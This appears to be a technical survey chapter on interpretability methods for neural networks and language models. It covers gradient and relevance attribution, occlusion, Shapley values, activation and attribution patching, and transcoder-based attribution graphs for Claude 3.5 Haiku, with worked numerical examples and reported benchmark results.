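Attention multiplies an attention weight by a value from an earlier token, and both depend on the input. If the two numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12. In normalisation, doubling all the inputs leaves the output unchanged, so the inputs multiplied by their gradients add up to 0, however large the output is. A method that conserves relevance therefore can't simply multiply inputs by gradients in either step.

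AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, is now a common set of rules for this purpose. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies it to the mistakes of language models. The starting signal is the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The word "Australia" supports both "Sydney" and "Canberra", so an attribution for "Sydney" alone might highlight it without explaining the error. Taking the difference removes support that the two answers share equally. The paper uses AttnLRP because its attributions were more faithful than those of the alternatives, even though AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation from layer to layer.

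Other recent work makes the backward pass easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which works on the record of basic operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients, so developers don't have to rewrite the rules for every architecture. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) start with the weights that convert the final hidden state into the chosen token's score and send them back through a linear approximation of the model. One forward and one backward pass give attributions for all the model's components, without a second prompt for comparison. The researchers report better faithfulness than existing methods on standard benchmarks.

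### Correcting the returning signal

These methods all produce rates of change or shares of a score. In *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu (2026) instead tries to turn the returning signal into an estimate of the activations that produced a chosen internal state. The signal needs correcting because, as in Rashid's network, transposing the weights does not invert them.

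Shu corrects the signal with linear maps fitted to data. Shu runs the network on several thousand calibration inputs, records the signal that returns to each chosen layer and that layer's true activations, and fits the linear map that best predicts the activations from the signal. For the sum 2a + b and a value of 5, the returning signal is 10 for a and 5 for b. If a and b vary independently and by the same amount, the best map turns these into 2 and 1, as the pseudoinverse does. If a and b are always equal in the data, it gives 5/3 for both. Like the patterns of Haufe and colleagues, the result depends on the data as well as the weights.

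One fixed map can't suit every input, because the network's local behaviour changes with the input. A second fitted map therefore corrects the estimate further. The method sends the estimate forward through a linear approximation of the network at the actual input and compares the result with the state above. It sends the mismatch back, and the second map uses it to predict the remaining error. The method then moves down to the next layer. After calibration, a new query needs only one pass down the network instead of a search.

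Shu tested the method on nine image classifiers with 1,024 photographs. The table shows the average similarity between the resulting picture and the original photograph for four of the classifiers. A score of 1 means the two are identical apart from overall brightness, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Network | One fitted map per layer | Both maps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.901 | 0.938 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.734 | 0.845 |
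| ViT-B/32 | 0.312 | 0.702 |
| Swin-T | 0.178 | 0.504 |

The uncorrected signal scored 0.0002 on ResNet18. On 16 images, a conventional search found inputs whose internal states closely matched the target, but these inputs had a similarity of only 0.035 to the photographs. The search took about 24 seconds per image, compared with 0.14 seconds for Shu's method. Shu acknowledges that the similarity scores are not a fair comparison, because the search starts from noise, while Shu's method uses the forward pass on the same photograph its output is compared with.

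In a swap test, Shu took the internal state from one photograph, A, and sent it back using the forward pass on another, B. On ResNet18, the resulting picture had a similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A. It resembled B about as closely as if the state had also come from B. As with Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures, most of what a viewer sees comes from the record of the forward pass, not from the state being examined.

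Shu regards this as part of the definition, since a feature exists only within the computation that produced it. Shu also argues that the method doesn't simply copy the photograph, because a state of all zeros gives a blank picture and different channels of the same layer give different pictures. The blank picture is weak evidence, because any method that only multiplies and adds signals, without adding constants, turns zeros into zeros. The differences between channels are stronger evidence, but a picture that closely resembles the photograph still doesn't show that the chosen state contains all that detail.

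For language, Shu used GPT-2 Small and sent back the output of one attention layer at the last of 16 tokens. The result is a vector for each input token, and the vector's magnitude indicates how strongly the method traces the output to that token. In 72 test contexts, the last word was ambiguous, like "bank" or "bat", and earlier words settled its meaning. These cue words received 35% of the total magnitude, compared with 16% for randomly chosen words in similar positions. The correction reduced the ambiguous word's own share from 51% to 17%.

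But the correction didn't clearly improve the contrast between cue words and random words. The uncorrected signal already favoured the cues by nearly as much, and the difference of 0.012 could easily be chance. Shu also chose the layer with the strongest effect after comparing six. In a test on 80 sentences where a verb had to agree with a distant noun rather than a nearer one, the corrected signal favoured the right position, while the uncorrected signal favoured the wrong one. Using only the first fitted map worked better still.

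Shu tested whether the chosen features affected the prediction by altering them inside the network. Removing 32 channels identified as important with the gradient reduced GPT-2's preference for its top token over the runner-up by 0.567 on average, while removing random channels had almost no effect. This is good evidence that those channels mattered, but the pictures add nothing to it, because Shu didn't use them to choose the channels or to test them.

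The fitted maps work only for the exact network they were calibrated on, and the maps for ConvNeXt-B take up 15.5 gigabytes. In GPT-2, Shu validated the method only for the last token. When a query starts from an earlier token, the method can assign much of the result to later tokens, which GPT-2 could not have used.

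## Changing part of the input or the network and running it forward again

The best evidence in Shu's study came from removing channels and running GPT-2 again, not from the returning signal. Researchers can test any part of an input or a network by changing it, running the network forward again and measuring how much the output changes. If they change only the input, they don't need to see the weights.

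### Covering or removing parts of the input

Occlusion covers one part of an image at a time and measures how the score changes. For the barred 7 that scored 0.95, we could blank out a block of 4 by 4 pixels, record the new score, and restore the block before moving to the next. The picture has 49 such blocks, so a full map takes 49 extra runs. If the score falls to 0.60 when a piece of the top stroke is covered, that piece contributed 0.35. If it rises to 0.97 when part of the bar is covered, that part was lowering the score by 0.02. Because occlusion compares actual outputs, it can detect these effects even where the score is flat around the input and the gradient misses them.

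LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced in 2016, removes several parts at once. It creates many variants of an input with random parts missing, runs the model on all of them, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to variants close to the original. The weights show how much each part matters near this input. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. By removing words and putting them back, LIME showed that the classifier relied on quirks of the collection that would not help it elsewhere.

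The variants are random, so a second run can give a different explanation, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns. A weighted sum can also fit badly when the effect of one part depends on another part.

### Shapley values

Occlusion also works poorly for such combinations. Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 only if both are 1 (logical AND). When both are 1, setting either to 0 lowers the output by 1, so each input gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2 even though the output is only 1. If the model instead outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 (OR), and both are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both inputs get a score of 0.

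Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the output between the inputs without this miscounting. We start with both inputs absent, add them one at a time and record how much each addition changes the output. We then average each input's effect over the two possible orders.

| Order | AND: a adds | AND: b adds | OR: a adds | OR: b adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
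| b, then a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when only those inputs are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values satisfy completeness. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on these values and showed that only one method of this additive kind has a certain set of desirable properties.

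But AND and OR now get identical explanations. Someone who wants to switch the output off needs to know that removing one input is enough for AND but not for OR. Occlusion gives the wrong total in both cases, but its explanations for AND and OR differ.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because twenty words have about a million subsets and 784 pixels have about 10^236. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) describes two common shortcuts. One averages over a random sample of orders. The other, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum to randomly chosen subsets, much as LIME does, but weights the subsets so that the result approximates the Shapley values.

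All these methods have to replace the part they remove, and the resulting input may be unlike anything in the network's training data. A grey square on a photograph can change the score because the network reacts to the square. White blocks avoid this on a handwritten digit, but they can't test the empty regions of an 8, which are already white. A blank baseline in integrated gradients has the same limitation. Using values from other examples can create impossible combinations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that KernelSHAP assumes inputs are independent. KernelSHAP might therefore combine the Celsius reading from a hot day with the Fahrenheit reading from a cold one, and we can learn little about any real day from the model's output for that input.

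### Copying an internal state from one run to another

Activation patching applies the same idea inside the network. It overwrites an activation with one from another run of the same network, which usually keeps the values more realistic. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used it to find where a language model recalls facts. The probabilities in steps 1 and 2 below come from an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), and the 0.5 in step 4 is only an illustration.

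1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its hidden states. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite one hidden state with the saved one, for example a middle layer's state at "le", the last token of "Needle". Let the later layers continue from there.
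4. Check whether the answer returns. If "Seattle" rises to 0.5, the copied state has restored (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 54% of what the noise removed.

Doing this for every token and layer produces a map. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of the MLPs (blocks of ordinary units that process each token separately) recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

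Copying states near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, also restored the answer, but this is less informative because the model computes its prediction from those states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that a copied state carries the results of all the clean computation that led to it. A large effect therefore shows that the information passed through that state, but the model may have computed it earlier.

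### How the choice of corruption changes the map

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the search in GPT-2 XL, but instead of adding noise they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The clear peak in the middle layers almost disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. They recommend swapping words because they suspect that noise puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces. In GPT-2 Small, for instance, noise made one component seem to harm a task that it normally helps with.

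The result also depends on which words are changed. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) traced the words that state the relation, such as "is in the city of", and found that the decisive position was their last token rather than the last token of the subject.

Patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying activations from one run to the other can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not a component that represents that the answer should be a country, because its activation is the same in both runs.

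The direction of copying also matters. Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the model needs the clean one. If a later component needs input from both A and B, restoring only A does nothing, but corrupting only A breaks the answer. If either input is enough, restoring A restores the answer and corrupting it does nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes a similar point about patching and removing components. With enough redundancy, each of several components can flip a decision on its own, even though the model doesn't need any particular one.

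### Backup components

This kind of redundancy exists in real language models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", and used a form of patching that changes a component's effect only along chosen connections.

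Each attention layer in GPT-2 Small has 12 heads, which separately select and copy information from earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced the other heads' activations with averages, these 26 heads still produced 87% of the original gap.

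The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John did not cause this increase.

But when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the gap shrank by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers labelled eight of them backup name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between whole attention layers. Removing a component can therefore make it look much less important than it is. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to measure the compensation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the gap by only 0.2, the rest of the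 network has made up for the other 0.3.

Backups are hard to find because they seem to do nothing while the main components work. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by several importance scores and measured how well each ranking put the eight known backups at the top, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best ranking calculated from the intact model reached 0.665. Ranking heads by how much the effect of removing them grew once the name movers were gone reached 0.941, but this method requires knowing which components to remove first.

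*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a "counterweight" opposes the main component's signal all the time, and that removing the signal releases the counterweight rather than switching anything on. Suppose a head contributes 3 − 3s to the answer, where s is the strength of the main signal. At full strength (s = 1) the head contributes 0 and looks dormant. Without the signal (s = 0) it contributes 3 and looks like a backup. Removing the signal completely can't distinguish this head from one that switches on. Halving the signal can, because this head would then contribute 1.5, whereas a switch might still contribute nothing.

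Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in this way in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream neurons and similar units, 68 responded reliably to the signal, 52 of them as counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights. These results are evidence against a sharp switch. However, the researchers acknowledge that other smooth curves could also fit, and the straight line holds only within the normal range of activations. Gong's measurements fit either account, since the head in the example also becomes more important once the signal is gone.

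### Estimating many patches from one gradient

Patching every component takes one run per component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, with the formula

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

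where a is a component's activation in the clean run, a′ is its activation in the corrupted run and M is the output being measured. The gradient comes from the clean run.

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate from a to a′. Kramár and colleagues found that this assumption often fails for attention. Suppose an attention weight is the sigmoid of a sum that falls from 6 to −2. The weight drops from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the estimated change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02. Their method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

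Estimates can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. A 10% overestimate of the indirect effect changes the 9 to 9.9, making the estimated total 0.1. AtP\* reduces this risk by repeating the backward pass, each time blocking the gradient through one layer.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors of attribution patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects in each combination, the average error was between 42% and 69% of the range of true effects on factual prompts, and between 7% and 44% on the other tasks. In GPT-2, the estimate for one head was 4.4 times too small and ranked it 27th instead of 7th.

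A proposed correction adds a term for the curvature of the output. If the output is a² and a rises from 1 to 2, the true change is 3. The gradient at a = 1 gives 2, and the curvature term adds the missing 1. With this correction, the error for Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task fell from 7.4% to 0.6%. For the small model Pythia-410M on the name task, the error rose from 22% to 47% because the change in activation was too large for a single step. Splitting the correction into five steps reduced it to 18%. On factual prompts, errors were still 32% to 64% with five steps.

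Another approach is to run a few exact patches and use them to correct the other estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that, on a given prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction. If three sampled estimates are too low by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the method adds the median, 0.2, to every estimate it hasn't checked. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error.

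### How accurately the methods find components

A method may correctly estimate the effect of each component and still fail to identify the set of components that produces a behaviour, called a circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark that tests how well methods find circuits. It keeps the connections that a method ranks highest, replaces the activations passed along all the others with those from a different prompt, and compares the result with the full model. The score is the average mismatch over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

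| Method | GPT-2 Small, name task | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, name task | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Exact patching did worse than its own approximation on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because it was too slow to run on as many examples. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, whereas the benchmark replaces many at once, so backups and other interactions can make the ranking wrong even if every measurement is right. Harder tasks also remain a problem. The best score for Llama-3.1 8B (lower is better) was 0.18 on difficult school science questions, compared with 0.01 on the name task.

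### From a component's location to what it represents

Meng and colleagues used their maps to choose a layer for editing facts, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Hase and colleagues tested whether the maps help with this choice, using 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. Edits also worked well at layers where patching had shown little trace of the fact. The maps may still show where information passes during a run, but they are a poor guide to where to change it.

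To find out what a state represents, researchers have to propose a meaning and test it. *MIB* tests, for example, whether a model adding 17 and 25 stores the carried 1 somewhere. If it does, copying only the carry from a run on 30 + 47, which carries nothing, into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues trained a method to find directions in the hidden state that behave like the carry. At the best layer, Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer in 65% of tests and Gemma-2 2B in 35%. On easy science questions, where the proposed variable was the letter of the answer, the same method reached 99% and 94%.

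Teams in a later competition based on the benchmark improved on these methods with non-linear translations of the hidden state, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). More flexible translations may find variables that linear ones miss, but they also make it easier to fit a wrong hypothesis to the model. A test for a carried 1 also won't reveal that the model adds numbers in some way nobody has thought of.

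## Tracing an output back through learned features

An attribution graph is a diagram of the parts of a model that contributed to one output, with a number for each contribution. It can reveal steps in the model's computation that nobody thought to look for, but people can read it only if each part stands for something they recognise.

Single neurons, the units in a model's MLPs, are often poor stopping points for such a trace. Many respond to several unrelated things, like the image unit in *Feature Visualization* that responded to cats, foxes and cars. If a trace ends at that unit, we don't know whether the network detected a cat or a car. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that one likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

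Two neurons can represent three concepts this way. Suppose concept A produces activations of (1, 0), B produces (0, 1) and C produces (0.6, 0.8). Each concept has its own direction, even though the first neuron is active for both A and C and the second for both B and C.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature activations f, then tries to rebuild x from f:

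f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty of strength λ, which pushes most feature activations to 0. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature. Developers usually fix each column's length at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

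If x is (3, 4), feature A with activation 3 and feature B with activation 4 rebuild it exactly, and so does feature C alone with activation 5. The penalty is 7λ for A and B together but 5λ for C, so training favours C. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

An autoencoder describes a state but not how a layer computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own activation function, so tracing the feature back through an MLP means accounting for all of them. A transcoder avoids this problem by approximating the whole MLP. It takes the MLP's input, activates a few features and predicts the MLP's output. Its reconstruction error is the difference between that prediction and the true output.

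Once transcoders replace the MLPs, a feature in one layer has a fixed direct weight to any feature in a later layer. If the earlier feature adds (2, 1) to the hidden state for each unit of activation, and the later one weights the hidden state by (3, −1), the direct weight is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5.

It isn't settled whether transcoders or autoencoders find better features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders matched or beat autoencoders on three small models. But it also reports that the developers of a collection for Google's Gemma 2 2B found transcoders worse in all six layers they compared.

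Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in layer k reads the hidden state there and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

aᵏ = JumpReLU(W_encᵏ xᵏ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, summed over all layers k up to l.

JumpReLU keeps a weighted sum above a threshold as it is and replaces anything lower with 0. The sparsity penalty also differs in that it uses the function tanh, which levels off, so activating another feature adds more to the penalty than strengthening one that is already very active. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average for each token.

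Letting features contribute to several layers makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version used only features from the first layer. But the original model may work through the intermediate steps. In the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other, which the shorter graph does not show.

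### Building the graph

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoder features gives a replacement model, which only approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt and trace the output through that:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one), the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide, and the output of every MLP.
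2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features, but keep the recorded attention patterns and divisors fixed.
3. For each token and layer, add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. The corrected model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Start from the score of the chosen output token and calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term contributed to it. Do the same for each of those features, and continue back to the input.
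5. Remove the parts that had little influence on the output.

The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is its effective weight. The effective weight adds up every direct route from s to t, including routes through the fixed attention patterns, but excludes routes through other features. A backward pass from the target finds the weights for all its sources at once. As in attribution patching, it uses gradients, but here it treats the attention patterns, divisors and MLP outputs as constants.

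Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. A "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and an effective weight of 1, so it contributes 3. An error term contributes −0.5, which brings the weighted sum for "say Austin" to 4.5.

For pruning, the method ignores the signs and converts these contributions into shares of 36%, 55% and 9%. It multiplies the shares along each path to the output, then adds up the results. If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the score for "Austin", the path through it gives "Texas" an influence of 36% × 50% = 18%. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections.

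For one prompt, this procedure restores the linear structure that made the small digit classifier readable. Templates in a deep network normally change with the input, but when everything except the features is held fixed, each feature's weighted sum has constant weights. The inputs to that sum are earlier features instead of pixels. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that read both images and text, describes the result as "locally linear" around the input.

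The graph includes the intermediate steps between input and output, in units that people can label, whereas a gradient connects the input directly to the output. The graph's weights are valid for only one prompt, so each prompt needs its own graph.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

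The researchers labelled the features in the graph and grouped those with similar roles. A two-step path ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". Another path ran from "capital" to "say a capital", which also contributed to "say Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut, with direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They fixed the groups of features in advance, then set the features in each group to a negative multiple of their original activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model's answers were no longer capitals.

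They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as the two-step explanation predicts.

This resembles activation patching, but the researchers changed a few labelled features instead of a whole state. The procedure holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so within that range a change to one feature must have the direct effects that the graph predicts, and those effects are not independent evidence. Effects on later features and on the answer could have differed from the prediction, and the researchers regard the effect on the answer as the most important evidence. The interventions often had to be stronger than normal activations, perhaps because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

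When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" led to features for sums ending in 5. Other features represented a sum of around 92, and the two paths together produced 95. The graph suggested this method, which a test for a carried digit would miss.

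When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 but keeping the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. There is good evidence that the two paths are separate, but the graph doesn't predict every answer. The result also agrees with earlier research on neurons, which found similar parallel rules without using transcoders.

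### How much the graphs leave out

Running the replacement model without error terms or fixed attention patterns tests how much the features can reproduce on their own. With the largest transcoder, its most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer research model in 50% of cases. The test was demanding because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports about 50% for cross-layer transcoders.

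Agreement can be much higher on easier material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but this was measured on prompts chosen for that study, so the figures aren't comparable. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports little loss in classification performance when transcoders replace only the late layers, but more when they replace all layers.

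Error terms make the output match exactly, so that match is no evidence that the features explain it. A better measure is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens instead of error terms. A second measure, completeness, is the share of the inputs to influential nodes that doesn't come from error terms. Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for graphs of one prompt:

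| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

So even in the better graph, 39% of the influence came from error terms, which nobody can interpret or trace further back. On unusual inputs, the errors can hide everything of interest. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request that the researchers had written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

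The features may also produce the right activations by a different mechanism than the original model uses. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the 18-layer model one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influences in the graphs. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same change to the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers, especially in the size of the effects, so short steps in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

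Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published case studies come from those successes. Some failures occur because a graph includes only active features, while an answer may depend on a feature that the model has switched off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to ask why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

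Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active for all of them. Grouping features by hand helps, though it takes time and involves subjective choices.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a different gap, because the graph then shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, without showing how the model identified B as the correct answer.

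### Adding attention and other kinds of models

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to explain the attention patterns. Before softmax, an attention head's score for an earlier token is the product of the current token's hidden state, a weight table and the earlier token's hidden state. If both states are sums of features, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features. For example, if the current token's feature has an activation of 2, the earlier token's feature has an activation of 3 and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair contributes 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

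For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names, particularly names of aunts and uncles. The researchers weakened the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only where they affected which token those heads attended to. Claude 3.5 Haiku then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

For a question about whether bananas are yellow, the researchers found one set of heads that responded when the colour and the object matched, and another that responded when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". More surprisingly, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first recalled the colour of a banana and then compared it with "yellow".

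This method is less simple than the original graphs. To separate the contributions of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the hidden state at every layer instead of transcoders. Contributions through the MLPs are therefore no longer linear and may hold only for inputs very close to the actual one. The method also cannot automatically identify why a head ignored other tokens, although all the tokens compete for its attention.

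The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University also replaced the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which uses thousands of simple heads to imitate an attention layer. Only a few heads are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* has graphs that combine Lorsa with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, including a new version of the Dallas example.

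Researchers have applied the original method to other models since Anthropic released software for it in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* applies it to language models with up to 14 billion parameters. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to the image generator FLUX.1. When transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs under study, without error terms, the images kept their overall composition and object positions but lost accuracy in textures and small details.

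Tracing an output this way requires first training a cross-layer transcoder, which takes more computing time for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. The larger estimate assumes more features and more training text.

### Whether the features belong to the model

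All these graphs rely on the learned features corresponding to something in the original model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) summarises the main results from 2025 and 2026 that cast doubt on this. When researchers trained the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, only about 30% of the features appeared both times. Classifiers that used autoencoder features to detect a concept did worse than plain logistic regression, a much simpler method. Prompting changed a model's behaviour more effectively than adjusting features did, and Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related task.

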